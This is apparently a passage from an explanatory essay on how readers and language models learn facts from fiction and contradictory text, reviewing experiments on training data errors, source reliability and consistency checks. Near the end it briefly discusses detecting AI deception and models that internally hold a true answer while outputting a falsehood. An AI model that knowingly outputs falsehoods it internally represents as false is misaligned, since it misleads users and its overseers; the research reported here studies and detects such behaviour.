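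If a learner accepted 1,000 incidental details from fiction, about 145 would be false at this error rate. It can do better by comparing unrelated works, using the same calculation as for witnesses. Suppose a question has 20 possible answers, all equally likely beforehand, and two novelists who have never read each other each answer it. Both will be right about 73% of the time (0.855²). If their mistakes are spread evenly over the other 19 answers, they will make the same mistake only about 0.1% of the time. So if they agree, their answer is more than 99.8% likely to be right.

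Novelists can be good witnesses to such things because they are not trying to testify about them. Two authors with different plots and politics have no common reason to invent the same railway line. A novel written by a language model would be weaker evidence. Open for Debate points out that such a novel is not the work of a reflective observer. A railway line in it presumably comes from other texts, which the learner may already have counted.

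### When unrelated novels share the same mistake

Chloroform takes minutes of steady breathing to make a person unconscious, but in many thrillers the victim collapses within seconds of a kidnapper pressing a soaked cloth over their face. Patients with amnesia usually know who they are and have trouble remembering anything new. In many films, a blow to the head instead erases a character's whole identity but leaves the ability to form new memories intact, and a second blow may bring everything back. The neuropsychologist Sallie Baxendale reviewed amnesia in the cinema for the *British Medical Journal* in 2004 and found that most films bear little relation to the real condition.

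These writers may never have read one another. They learned the convention from the genre as a whole, and it suits all of them because it moves the plot quickly. So they can all make the same mistake without copying one another, as witnesses at a biased line-up can.

Suppose that if chloroform really worked in seconds, each thriller that features it would show this with probability 0.95. If it doesn't, and there is no convention, each author would still invent it with probability 0.2. But suppose there is also a 30% chance that, if the claim is false, a convention has spread among thriller writers, so that each of them shows it with probability 0.95 anyway. A learner that starts at even odds would then reach these results:

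| Thrillers, all agreeing | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2 | 69% |
| 2 | 3.0 | 75% |
| 3 | 3.3 | 77% |
| 10 | 3.3 | 77% |

Thrillers after the third add almost no evidence, because the likelihood ratio cannot exceed 1 divided by the probability of a shared false convention. Here that limit is 1/0.3, or about 3.3. For an incidental railway line, the chance that novelists all share a false convention might be one in a thousand, which would raise the limit to 1,000. Ten novels that agree are therefore much stronger evidence about railways than about chloroform, which is the main reason to sort claims before comparing works.

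Evidence from outside the genre has no such limit. Suppose the learner finds a surgeon's memoir that describes patients taking several minutes to lose consciousness. If this description is 20 times more probable if chloroform is slow than if it works in seconds, the probability that it works in seconds falls from 77% to about 14%, however many thrillers the learner has read. Jokes and deliberate exceptions can also help the learner recognize conventions. *The Return of the Living Dead* has running zombies because its makers knew that audiences expected zombies to stumble. Authors rarely go out of their way to defy a fact about the world, so a claim that other authors joke about or deliberately contradict is probably a convention.

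Lewis's account of dragon stories shows why agreement alone cannot reveal that sources are fictional. He observed that readers combine what they learn about dragons from several tales, just as students of history combine several sources. Readers can therefore infer that the dragon Scrulch breathes fire, even from stories that don't mention Scrulch. A learner that pooled every dragon tale in the library would form a detailed and consistent picture of dragons, but it would have learned only about the genre. It would need other books to learn that zoologists have never described a dragon.

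### Experiments on how people learn from stories

Human readers automatically use their own knowledge to fill in a story. Friend cites a 1992 experiment by Gernsbacher, Goldsmith and Robertson in which people read about Tom, who steals money from the till of a shop where his friend Joe works and later learns that Joe has lost his job over it. Without being told how Tom felt, people read a sentence about his guilt faster than one about his pride or shyness. In a further test, people only had to pronounce a printed word after the story, and they were slower when the word did not match the implied emotion. They had apparently inferred Tom's guilt while still reading.

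Readers are also selective about which facts they carry into a story. Weisberg and Goodstein (2009), whose results Friend reports, gave people three stories that ranged from realistic to very unrealistic and asked them whether various real-world facts that the stories never mentioned were true in them.

- In the realistic story, people accepted about three-quarters of the mathematical and scientific facts, such as that 2 + 2 = 4 and that people have hearts.
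- In the other two stories, they accepted mathematical facts at the same rate but only about half of the scientific ones.
- Even in the least realistic story, they accepted over a quarter of the social conventions, such as that it is rude to pick one's nose.

Somewhat surprisingly, a quarter of the mathematical and scientific facts failed even in the realistic story, which does not fit the Reality Assumption well as a description of what people do. But Friend claims that the assumption is a starting point, and the pattern supports that. So does a 1998 study by Graesser and colleagues, which used chapters from Alan Lightman's novel *Einstein's Dreams*, where time runs backwards, in circles or not at all. Most readers drew correct inferences when ordinary assumptions about time still applied. When they had to reason with the strange kind of time, only readers with literary training did better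 than chance.

Other experiments have tested export directly. In *Learning facts from fiction*, Marsh, Meade and Roediger (2003) had people read short stories containing correct, misleading or neutral references to general facts. On a later general knowledge test, correct references led to more right answers, and misleading ones led to more of the matching wrong answers. Many people also believed they had known the answers, including the false ones, before reading the stories. So the readers exported incidental details, as the sorting method recommends, but lost track of where they came from. Butler, Dennis and Marsh (2012) found the same effect for claims that a story never states but readers can deduce by combining two references. Readers later gave these deductions as answers, whether or not they were true.

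Fiction can shift readers' beliefs, but it is less clear whether knowing a story's setting protects them. Prentice, Gerrig and Bailis (1997) gave students at Yale and Princeton a story set at one of the two universities, in which characters made weak or unsupported claims, such as that mental illness is contagious. Students who read about the other university moved towards the claims, but students who read about their own did not. The researchers suggested that people examine a story more critically when they know its setting. Wheeler, Green and Brock (1999) tried to replicate this and found that readers' beliefs moved towards the story's claims about as much when the setting was familiar as when it was unfamiliar.

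The influence of false claims in fiction does not necessarily fade. Appel and Richter (2007) tested people immediately after they read a story containing false claims and again two weeks later, and found that the story had more influence at the second test, possibly because people forget that a claim came from fiction sooner than they forget the claim. *Memory of fictional information* (2023), a review, proposes several mechanisms that mostly keep fact and fiction apart in memory. People reason about whether the content is plausible, try to recall its source, and may have linked the memory to the idea of fiction when they formed it. When these mechanisms fail, what people read in a story can affect their beliefs about the real world. A text-only learner that stored the book's title with every claim would at least avoid forgetting where the claim came from.

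Walker, Gopnik and Ganea (2015) read realistic stories to some preschool children and fantastical stories to others, with 108 children in total. Each story contained a cause and effect that was new to the children, such as a flower that gives people hiccups when they smell it. Children who heard the realistic version were more likely to say that the same thing would happen in real life, and the difference grew between the ages of three and five. Their caution about fantastical stories is sensible, because an author who departs from reality in many obvious ways has probably also done so in less obvious ones. But a text-only learner can't compare stories with the world around it, as the children could, so it can judge whether a story is realistic only by comparing it with other texts.

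### Can fiction give knowledge?

Everyone in this debate agrees that readers form beliefs from fiction and that some of those beliefs are true. They disagree about whether the true ones count as knowledge. "Truth and Trust in Fiction", a 2017 paper by the philosophers Gregory Currie and Anna Ichino, argues for the sceptical side. Experiments give one reason for scepticism. Readers in Marsh's study accepted misleading details along with correct ones, and a belief that someone would have formed just as readily if it had been false does not look like knowledge. Editors also don't have to check a novel's facts, and novelists benefit from being able to make claims convincing whether or not the claims are true.

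Friend is more optimistic. She holds that fiction, like non-fiction, is about the real world, even when it invites readers to imagine that world differently. On her view, it is unsurprising that people learn from novels, because they use the same background knowledge to understand a novel as a history book, and in both cases they have to decide which parts to believe. She thinks it is harder to explain how people learn from fiction if one separates it from reality.

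Friend's argument removes one reason for thinking that fiction can't give knowledge, but a book can be about the real world and still be unreliable, as dishonest memoirs are. The sceptics' argument is strongest against readers who accept whatever a story contains, and weaker against those who export only incidental details, compare unrelated authors and remember which book each claim came from. These more careful readers would still form some false beliefs, as newspaper readers also do.

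Lewis described another way to learn from fiction, which does not require trusting the author. People sometimes have plenty of evidence for a claim they have never thought of. A story can suggest the claim, and they then see that what they already knew supports it. A text-only learner might benefit from this more than most readers, since a large library must contain much evidence that nobody has put together. For example, a novel about a doctor who poisons his patients could prompt the learner to re-examine the death certificates signed by one doctor.

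He also thought that fiction could show that something is possible. He found it hard to tell whether a dignified beggar could exist, and suggested that an author could prove that one could by writing a detailed enough story about one.

Lewis warned that each of these methods can mislead. An author who seems to be keeping to the facts may be mistaken or may want to deceive. A hidden contradiction in a story may persuade readers that something impossible could happen. Lewis thought that Isaac Asimov's novel *The End of Eternity* becomes inconsistent because its conception of time travel changes partway through. If the evidence people already have is misleading, a story may lead them to a false belief they would never have thought of by themselves. For example, a learner whose library consisted mostly of thrillers would have plenty of stored evidence about chloroform, and one more novel might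 lead it to notice the pattern and believe it.

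## What language models learn from contradictory training text

During training, a language model learns from a thriller and a surgeon's memoir in the same way, by predicting the next token. Nobody tells it which texts are fiction, and many of the nonfiction texts contradict one another. Roland and So (2026), in *Generative AI & Fictionality*, note that the most popular training datasets have included large collections of novels since the first GPT model. *The AI Fiction Paradox* (2026) suggests, as a hunch, that developers value these books because novels often show each step that led to an outcome, while many other texts report only the outcome, and because novels show several people acting on different information. If the hunch is right, developers want novels for much the same background knowledge that a plot takes for granted, but the novels also contain false details such as the thriller's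 chloroform.

Training on contradictory text may still favour the truth. Much of the text describes the same world, so whatever helps a model predict one accurate report should help it predict others. Researchers have tested how strong this effect is by training models on text in which they control every error.

### Why scattered errors cost more to store

A model that predicts a text well can also compress it. If the model gives the next token a probability p, a suitable code can store that token in −log₂ p bits. A token with probability 1/2 therefore costs one bit, and one with probability 1/12 costs about 3.6. The penalty that training reduces is the same quantity with a different logarithm, so training pushes a model towards a shorter encoding of its text. The minimum description length principle, which Jorma Rissanen proposed in 1978, also counts the size of the model. The best model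 M of some data D is the one that minimises

L(M) + L(D | M)

where L(M) is the number of bits it takes to describe the model, and L(D | M) is the number it takes to describe the data with the model's help.

Suppose a learner reads 5,000 algebra problems, each solved once correctly and once wrongly. The correct solutions all follow from a few rules. If the wrong ones are scattered, with 12 equally likely errors for each problem, the learner has to memorise which error each problem received. That takes 5,000 × log₂ 12, or about 17,900 bits. But if every wrong solution follows one false rule, such as multiplying only the first term in a bracket, the learner can store that rule in perhaps a few hundred bits and derive all 5,000 wrong answers from it. This argument implies that the truth should have an advantage over scattered errors but not over a coherent falsehood, meaning a false account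 whose parts fit together and follow a rule.

The first half of this argument has a gap. If half of the solutions in the training text are wrong, a learner gets the lowest penalty by giving wrong answers half of the probability in total, even if it can't predict which error will come next. Scattered errors take more bits to encode, but that doesn't justify giving them less total probability than their share of the text. If real models do favour correct answers beyond their share of the text, this is probably because the models fall short of this ideal. For example, they may learn the correct rules before they learn the full range of errors.

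### Comparing the right answer with every wrong one

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained models from scratch on contradictory text. The main experiments used four model sizes, from 3.5 million to 86 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Each corpus had 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation, each appearing once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one.

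One problem is to simplify 3(2x + 5) − 4x, and the correct answer is 2x + 15. In the corpus of random errors, a wrong solution might contain an error in the last step and give 2x + 11. In the corpus with a coherent false rule, the rule for every problem of this type is to multiply only the first term in the bracket, so the answer here is 2x + 5.

Researchers usually test a model trained on contradictory text by checking whether it gives a higher probability to the right answer than to one wrong answer. This can make the model look much more accurate than it is. Suppose a model has learned that half of all solutions are wrong, but can't predict which of 12 possible errors appears in the wrong solutions to a given problem. It gives the right answer a probability of 50% and each error about 4%. The right answer is then twelve times as likely as any single error, so the model passes every comparison,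 even though it gives wrong answers a total probability of 50%.

Krestnikov avoids this by adding up the probabilities of all the errors that his program could have produced for the problem:

summed share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + P(error 1) + P(error 2) + …)

Each problem appeared once with a right answer and once with a wrong one, so a model that reproduced these frequencies would score 50%, no matter how many errors were possible. The table gives his results, averaged over four training runs at each size. The last two columns are sums of shares.

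| Parameters | Right answer beats the one error in the corpus | Share against random errors | Share against one false rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 71.7% | 18.6% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 84.1% | 31.6% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 89.2% | 44.1% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 87.4% | 59.0% | 48.8% |

The 86-million-parameter model gave the right answer a higher probability than a single wrong answer in 87.4% of comparisons. When all the wrong answers were counted together, the right answer had only 59.0% of the probability, a modest advantage. With a second corpus, in which each problem appeared only with a right solution or only with a wrong one, the figure was 59.4% at the same model size.

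The smaller models' low scores don't show that they favoured errors. A small model gives some probability to answers it never saw, and the summed share counts all of that against the truth. Krestnikov checked this by training models on a related corpus with no errors. The largest gave the right answer 99.7% of the probability, but the smallest gave it only 64.1%. On the second corpus the advantage already appeared at 12 million parameters, so 86 million is the only one of these four sizes at which both corpora show it.

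Scattered errors can be fairly harmless even if a model assigns the right answer no more probability than its share of the training text. A model often outputs its most probable answer, and the right answer can be the most probable simply because the remaining probability is split among different errors. When Krestnikov tested his largest models on 500 new problems, those trained on random errors got 52.8% right, compared with 35.5% for those trained on the false rule.

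### A coherent false rule keeps its share

In the main experiments, the right answer never got more than half of the probability when the alternative was a single false rule. Its share was slightly below half because the false solutions were a little shorter, and shorter strings tend to get more probability. For problems whose right and wrong solutions had the same length, the right answer's share was between 46.7% and 49.3%.

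With a false rule, the models mostly followed the majority. The smallest models ranked the false answer above the true one in 72% of cases when 60% of the training solutions used the rule, and in 90% when 80% did. Comparing the two answers directly is fair here because each problem has only one possible wrong answer. Random errors misled the models less, even when they outnumbered correct solutions. An 86-million-parameter model trained on four different random errors for every correct solution still assigned about 36% of the probability to the right answer, although only 20% of the solutions were correct.

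Krestnikov also tested ordinary prose, using 20,000 paragraphs from Wikipedia. In half of the text, he replaced names according to a fixed scheme, so that France always became Japan and Paris always became Tokyo. Given true and altered versions of new paragraphs, the models ranked the true version higher only 46 to 49% of the time. The altered text was as consistent as the original, and the models had no outside sources to compare it with.

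That last condition matters. If nothing else in the library contradicts a false rule of algebra, a learner has nothing to check it against, as if it were reading a novel and had no other books. In a large library, a false claim usually conflicts with something, and two of Krestnikov's results hint that such conflicts help models favor the truth. In one experiment, he added checks that linked different types of problem. The models then ranked the right answer above the false one in 60 to 71% of cases, compared with 47 to 51% without the checks. However, he reports only the pairwise measure for this experiment, which is less dependable.

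The other result is an exception to Krestnikov's main finding. One false rule made the first multiplication in a problem wrong by a fixed amount and left the rest of the working correct. Although the rule was simple, the right answer still received 55.6% of the probability at 86 million parameters and 62.6% at 3.5 million. Krestnikov has no tested explanation. The correct arithmetic in the rest of each solution may have counted against the rule, but nobody has checked this.

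### Is compression the reason?

Krestnikov claimed in the first version of his paper that the truth's advantage grows as the false system becomes longer to describe, that coherent errors push the truth below chance, and that the effect exists at every size. He withdrew all three claims after introducing the summed share.

His main evidence had been an experiment in which the wrong solutions followed several false rules, with one picked at random for each problem. The right answer won 47% of pairwise comparisons with one false rule, 79% with two and 90% with ten. But its summed share was 47.9% with one rule, 47.8% with two and 38.7% with ten. It had won more comparisons because the probability of the errors was split among more wrong answers, and not, as it had appeared, because it was harder to remember which rule applied to which problem.

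He then varied the length of a single false rule. The rule added an amount, taken from a table of 1, 4, 16 or 64 entries, to a product. A longer table takes more bits to store, so if compression explained the preference, the right answer's share should rise with the table's length. At 86 million parameters, the shares were 55.6%, 51.9%, 52.6% and 51.3%. Krestnikov concludes that compression still motivates the experiments and offers an interpretation of their results, but that he has not measured it as a mechanism.

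A rough calculation also suggests that Krestnikov's models had enough capacity to memorise the scattered errors. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models on invented biographies and estimated that a model stores about one bit per parameter if each fact appears 100 times in training, and about two bits if each appears 1,000 times. At the lower rate, even his smallest model could store 3.5 million bits, nearly 200 times what the errors require. If the models failed to memorise the errors, it was probably because each one appeared too few times in training.

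What did change the result was whether a model could work out which error was coming. In a further experiment, Krestnikov scored nearly all the models against the same set of about 17 possible errors per problem, and varied only how the corpus chose among them. In the simplest version, the last digit of one number in the problem determined the error. These results are for models of 474 million parameters on new problems:

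| How the corpus chose its wrong answer | Right answer's summed share |
|---|---|
| At random | 54.9% |
| By a calculation on all the numbers, which no model learned | 54.8% |
| By the last digits of three numbers | 48.8% |
| By the last digits of two numbers | 49.2% |
| By the last digit of one number | 43.4% |
| One false rule throughout (only one possible error) | 49.9% |

The pattern held in models of up to 3.08 billion parameters. At every size from 418 million upwards, the right answer's share was about 55 to 57% against random errors, 49 to 51% against one false rule and 43 to 45% when a single digit determined the error. So an error counts as scattered only if the model can't learn the rule behind it. Errors that look random to a reader may follow a rule the model can learn, and the right answer then loses its advantage.

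At 474 million parameters, the right answer still held about 65% of the probability when compared only with the error that the digit selected. Its share of the total probability fell below half because the models also gave some probability to the other errors. The models may therefore have become less sure of the right answer without coming to favour the false ones, and Krestnikov can't tell which happened from the results he saved.

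Krestnikov did this work alone and without dedicated funding, and someone else needs to replicate it. Nearly all of it concerns one family of formal mathematics problems. Most of the conditions above a billion parameters had only two training runs, each covering less than half of its corpus. A 413-million-parameter model of an older design scored 51.2% against random errors, too close to chance to show whether the effect exists in that design. Krestnikov makes no claim about commercial models, which are far larger and are trained on far more varied text. The finding that a coherent false rule keeps its share is the more secure one, because it recurred in several corpora and at every size, with the one exception described above.

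### Learning which sources to rely on

Krestnikov's solutions carry no sign of who wrote them, so his models could use only the content. Most real text does carry such signs, including web addresses, bylines and writing style. A model might do a kind of truth discovery that nobody programmed, by learning which of these signs accompany reliable statements and then giving more weight to new statements that carry them.

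Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, found an effect of this kind. They started with Pythia-2.8B, a model with 2.8 billion parameters already trained on a large body of ordinary text. They trained it further on six questions and answers about each of 4,000 famous people, replacing each person's name with a meaningless alias. For example, a question might ask what "xyz" did, with the answer "Queen". Separate documents defined the aliases. Each definition consisted of one of two tags, which were random six-character strings, followed by the alias and a name, as in "qwerty xyz Cleopatra".

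The training had two stages:

1. *Learning about the tags.* The model read definitions together with questions and answers. Definitions with the first tag always fitted the answers. Those with the second tag never did, so an alias that supposedly meant Socrates might belong to somebody who had lived in the United Kingdom.
2. *Reading new definitions.* The model read definitions of new aliases, some with each tag, and no questions about them. All of these definitions were correct.

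The researchers then asked the model about the new aliases. It answered more questions correctly when the definition had carried the first tag, so it had learned more from those definitions. The second stage of training didn't reward this, and the model had learned to predict both kinds of definition equally well. The difference was small, but it held up over 20 runs, each with new random tags and aliases. The researchers call this implicit meta-learning because ordinary training had changed how the model learned from later text.

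The effect first became noticeable at one billion parameters and grew with size, perhaps because the smaller models had not learned enough about Socrates to detect a wrong definition. It also appeared in other families of language model, in a network that processes images, and, weakly, in a much smaller language model trained from scratch on a number puzzle.

The model could rely too heavily on a tag. The researchers varied how often each tag was correct in the first stage. When the tags were no better than chance, the model ignored them and relied on whether a definition fitted the answers. When the tags were right 95% of the time, it learned false definitions with the good tag more readily than true definitions with the bad one. A truth-discovery program has the same weakness when it accepts a false claim from a source that is otherwise accurate.

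In the second stage, the researchers also included definitions with a third tag that was new to the model. When asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did better on definitions with this new tag than on those with the good one. It should have done worse with the new tag if it had learned only to rely on the good one, and equally well with both if it had learned only to discount the bad one. The researchers say they are unsure why this happened. When they combined the two stages into one, the model did better with the good tag than with the new one, as they had expected.

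The researchers are also unsure what causes the main effect. One proposal is that learning a definition with the good tag also helps the model answer the matching questions, because the definition and the questions push its parameters in similar directions during training. After the first stage, these directions were more similar for new definitions with the good tag than for those with the bad tag. Another proposal is that the model stores the two kinds of definition separately and learns to use only one store. However, the researchers could not recover the tag from the model's internal state while it was answering, so it probably does not retrieve a claim's source and then use or ignore the claim accordingly.

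A "reliable" tag in this experiment is one whose definitions help to predict other text. In the researchers' data these definitions were also true, because the answers in the first stage were mostly facts about real people. But false statements can easily help to predict other text too. In a library full of Sherlock Holmes sequels, a statement from one of Conan Doyle's stories helps a great deal in predicting what the other books will say. A model might therefore learn to absorb anything with Conan Doyle's name on it, including fictional details such as Holmes's address. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that widespread conspiracy theories and common misunderstandings could mislead a model in the same way. Their experiments use only artificial data, so the size of the effect in ordinary training is unknown.

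### Style and web addresses as clues

A writer's style is a more natural clue than a random tag. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) invented 1,000 people, each with a birth date, birthplace, university, subject and employer. They wrote conflicting biographies of each person in two styles. For example, Olivia Hamilton might be born in Nanjing in 2012 in a newspaper-style text, but in Paris in 1803 in one that opened with "Once upon a time". They trained LLaMA2-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model, on equal numbers of both, then checked which version the model assigned a higher probability.

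| Styles in conflict | Model gave the first style's version a higher probability |
|---|---|
| Newspaper against novel | 63.9% |
| Scientific report against novel | 61.8% |
| Newspaper against social media | 60.7% |
| Good spelling against poor spelling | 59.5% |
| Newspaper against scientific report | 50.3% |
| Social media against novel | 50.2% |

The model still favored newspapers 64.8% of the time when the researchers wrote the test sentences like a novel, so it was not just matching the style of those sentences. Three other models, two of them Chinese, also favored newspapers over social media, and in one family of models this preference grew with model size.

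Li and colleagues think models acquire this preference because formal text agrees more often with the rest of their training text. To test this, they invented two groups of newspapers. For some of the people the newspapers described, nine neutral biographies supported the first group's version for every one that supported the second's. The model then favoured the first group's claims about other people, for whom it had no further evidence. When the biographies supported both groups equally, it favoured neither. The model could learn the difference even when all the claims came from one invented newspaper and only the volume number, above or below 1,000, separated reliable issues from unreliable ones.

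The researchers also changed the model's existing preference for newspapers over novels. It disappeared when newspapers and novels agreed equally often with the other biographies, and reversed when the novels agreed nine times as often. So style worked like Krasheninnikov's tags, as a sign of how well a text was likely to fit with others, and the model had no fixed preference for formal prose. These experiments, too, used invented biographies and added training to finished models, so they can't show that the original preference arose in this way.

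Distrusting the style of a novel is sensible for a learner with a typical library, but it is cruder than sorting a story's claims by whether the author had a reason to invent them. It would lower the learner's confidence in the real railway line to Leatherhead as much as in the invented snake. It also does not protect against a hoax written in the style of a scientific report.

A model can use an explicit label, such as a web address, as a clue to which text is useful. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed their biographies with seven times as much "junk" text, models stored about 20 times less of the useful information, even though they saw each useful fact 100 times. Adding the same marker to the start of every useful text, as one might put "wikipedia.org" before every Wikipedia paragraph, reduced the loss from a factor of 20 to a factor of two, although nobody told the models what the marker meant.

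This is strong evidence that a label helps determine what a model stores, but it has little to do with truth. Krasheninnikov and colleagues point out that "useful" in this experiment refers to how often documents about a subject appear, not whether they agree with other text. A label on the Sherlock Holmes stories would presumably help a model store Holmes's fictional Baker Street address as well as it would a fact.

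### Do models group truthful writers together?

A model that has learned which sources are dependable about medicine might not have learned which are dependable about law. In *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) proposed that models apply what they learn about one subject to another by grouping similar writers. Andreas had shown that a small network could infer which type of author wrote an article. Joshi and colleagues suggested that truthful writers share features, such as a formal style and agreement about certain facts, and that a model learns to represent them as a group with a common character, or persona. Once the model has placed a writer in that group, it can predict true statements from the writer on subjects where it has never seen the writer's work.

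Researchers trained Alpaca, a chatbot-style model from 2023, on true answers to questions that many people answer with a popular misconception. Its share of true answers to other questions of this kind rose from 39% to 74% according to an automatic judge, and from 32% to 58% by the researchers' own scoring. The questions were unrelated, so learning that blood type doesn't affect personality gave the model no information about the weather. Similar training on ordinary trivia questions produced no improvement.

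The researchers admit that part of this gain may come from a simpler pattern, since "no" is the right answer to many of the questions. On a separate set of misconceptions, the share of true answers rose only from 54% to 59%, which is within the margin of error. Training on false answers clearly lowered that share on both sets, from 39% to 10% on the first and from 54% to 31% on the second.

To see where such a grouping comes from, Joshi and colleagues trained a small network on equations by imaginary writers. Each symbol had a true meaning and a false one, such as addition, so that 3 and 2 gave 5, and subtraction, so that they gave 1. In one version, some writers nearly always used the true meanings and others nearly always used the false ones. Given equations from a new writer who had used the true meanings of three symbols, the network correctly predicted that this writer would also use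 the true meaning of a fourth. In the other version, each writer was truthful about a different set of symbols. The training equations still included the true meaning of every symbol, but the network predicted false answers even for the most truthful new writer.

So the network could extend truthfulness to a new subject only when the same writers were truthful about many subjects. Much real text seems to meet this condition, but the Holmes stories are an exception because they describe streets accurately and invent the residents.

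The experiment also has the mirror-image problem from truth discovery. The researchers decided at random which meaning of each symbol to call true, so the network could learn from the equations which writers belonged together but not which camp was right. In the experiment with Alpaca, the added training determined which camp the model favored, and it could steer the model toward either one.

Language models might learn to favor true statements from real text alone if true statements were easier to predict than false ones. Joshi and colleagues left open whether they are. Krestnikov's later results suggest that true answers have a small advantage over errors with no learnable pattern, but usually none over falsehoods that are as orderly as the truth.

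Joshi and colleagues also examined the small network's internal state just before it gave an answer. A simple linear readout recovered the true answer at least 92% of the time and the false one at least 79% of the time, whichever kind of writer the network was imitating. The network had apparently computed both answers and then output the one that suited the writer. If larger models do the same, a model that repeats a falsehood may also contain the correct answer.

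## Using consistency to find out what a trained model holds true

Researchers can ask a trained model the same question many times, ask it about the opposite claim, or read its internal activations while it answers, none of which they can do with a book. These tests all check for consistency and need no answer key. If a model repeats a falsehood but also contains the correct answer, as the small network trained by Joshi and colleagues did, one of these tests might reveal that answer.

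### Asking the same question ten times

Chatbots usually choose each token at random according to the model's probabilities, so the same question can get different answers. Semantic entropy measures how much those answers differ in meaning. Sebastian Farquhar and others proposed it in 2024 to catch confabulations, which are things a model makes up. The idea, as *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) explains, is that widely varying answers indicate a lack of knowledge.

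Suppose the question is when the railway reached Leatherhead. *HalluScan* (2026) sets out the steps:

1. Ask the question several times, here ten, and keep every answer.
2. Group the answers by meaning. A second model judges whether one answer implies another, and two answers belong together only if each implies the other. "It opened in 1859" and "The line dates from 1859" go together. "In the 1850s" stays out, because it doesn't imply 1859.
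3. Divide the size of each group by ten to get its share, pₖ.
4. Calculate the entropy, H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ.

If six of ten answers give 1859, two give 1849, one gives 1867 and one gives 1885, the shares are 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, and the entropy is about 1.09 using natural logarithms. The entropy would be 0 if all ten answers gave the same year, and would reach its maximum of log 10, or about 2.30, if they gave ten different years. Without grouping the answers by meaning, ten differently worded sentences that all meant 1859 would also score 2.30.

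This formula doesn't use the correct year. A model that never learned the date has to guess, and its guesses will usually vary. But a model may instead have picked up from thrillers the false claim that chloroform works within seconds. When asked how fast the drug works, it may repeat that claim in ten different wordings, and the entropy will be 0.

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions. It consistently gets 850 right, guesses wrongly on 100 and gives the same wrong answer every time on 50. A detector that catches every guess would raise the accuracy of the remaining answers from 85% to about 94%, but it would miss the 50 repeated errors. Krestnikov's experiments suggest that scattered errors in the training text could lead to the guesses, and that a coherent false rule could lead to the repeated errors.

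*Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) applies semantic entropy to single claims. It takes 25 answers to a prompt and sorts them by whether they support the claim, contradict it or do neither. The paper describes the score as depending only on the model's own output probabilities, so the score misses errors that the model makes consistently. Sampling takes a lot of compute, so *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) estimates the entropy from the model's internal state instead, but even a perfect estimate would miss the same errors. *HalluScan* interprets low entropy as a sign of factual grounding, which seems too generous when the training text contains a popular mistake about the subject.

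### Comparing answers to related questions

A model can give the same answer every time it is asked a question and still contradict that answer when asked a related one. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested for such contradictions in forecasts, where nobody yet knows the right answer. For example, if a model gives each of two parties a 60% chance of winning the same election, at least one forecast must be too high.

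They measure such a contradiction by how much money a bettor could make from it. If a bookmaker bought $1 tickets at those prices, the bettor could sell it one on each party for a total of $1.20 and would have to pay out at most $1. Paleka and colleagues use a more elaborate market, in which prices move as people trade, because it gives higher scores to contradictions between forecasts near 0% or 100%. Forecasts of 50% for a claim and 60% for its negation add up to ten points more than 100% and score 0.01. Forecasts of 89% and 1% add up to ten points less than 100% but score nearly 0.06.

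The researchers applied ten such checks to forecasters built on eight language models, then compared the results with the forecasters' accuracy. They measured accuracy by the Brier score, which averages the squared difference between each forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't). Some questions came from prediction websites, and a model generated others from news articles. In this table, F is the forecast probability, and a correlation near 1 means that the more inconsistent forecasters were also less accurate.

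| Check | Rule | Website questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | F(P) + F(not P) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | F is the same for both wordings | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Either-or | F(P or Q) lies between the larger of F(P) and F(Q) and their sum | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| Conditional | F(P) × F(Q if P) = F(P and Q) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| All ten combined | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

A second measure of inconsistency gave combined correlations of 0.85 and 0.66. The models' error rates on a general knowledge test had lower correlations with their forecasting errors, at 0.55 and 0.38. So consistency was a fairly good guide to which forecaster was better, and the conditional check was especially good. The simplest check compares the answers to a claim and its negation, and a forecaster that answers 50% to everything passes it perfectly. This check was useless or worse on the news questions.

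These correlations compare whole forecasters, so they do not show that a model's consistent answers are more accurate than its inconsistent ones. Paleka and colleagues also acknowledge that better models may just be better at both consistency and accuracy. In a more direct test, they adjusted one model's forecasts to make them fit together. The model became more consistent on the checks used for the adjustment, but it did not reliably improve on other checks or in accuracy. They also cite a 2023 study by Raj and others that found little or no correlation between consistency across paraphrases and accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. One would expect this result if models repeat misconceptions as consistently as facts.

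A model can also contradict itself without being dishonest. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that a prompt sometimes seems to change what a model believes, so a model that contradicts what it wrote in another conversation may be honest in both. They find role-play just as hard to classify. A model playing Dr Watson will say that Holmes lives in Baker Street, and a comparison with its ordinary answers would count this as a contradiction even though the model had only changed roles.

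### Searching the model's internal state

The methods so far depend on what a model writes, which may not match what it represents internally. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), Burns, Ye and colleagues therefore looked for the truth inside the network. Their method, contrast-consistent search, turns each yes-or-no question into a pair of statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The researchers run each statement through the model and record its internal state, a long list of numbers, at the last token.

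The two states differ partly because one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". To remove this difference, the researchers subtract the average "Yes" state from every "Yes" state and the average "No" state from every "No" state. They then look for a weighted sum of the remaining numbers that a standard function can convert into a probability that the statement is true. Nobody tells the program which statements are true. It chooses the weights that minimise this loss, averaged over all the questions:

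loss = [p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + min{p(yes), p(no)}²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second penalises indecision, because otherwise the program could make the first term zero by giving 0.5 to everything. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25, and 0.9 and 0.9 give 1.45.

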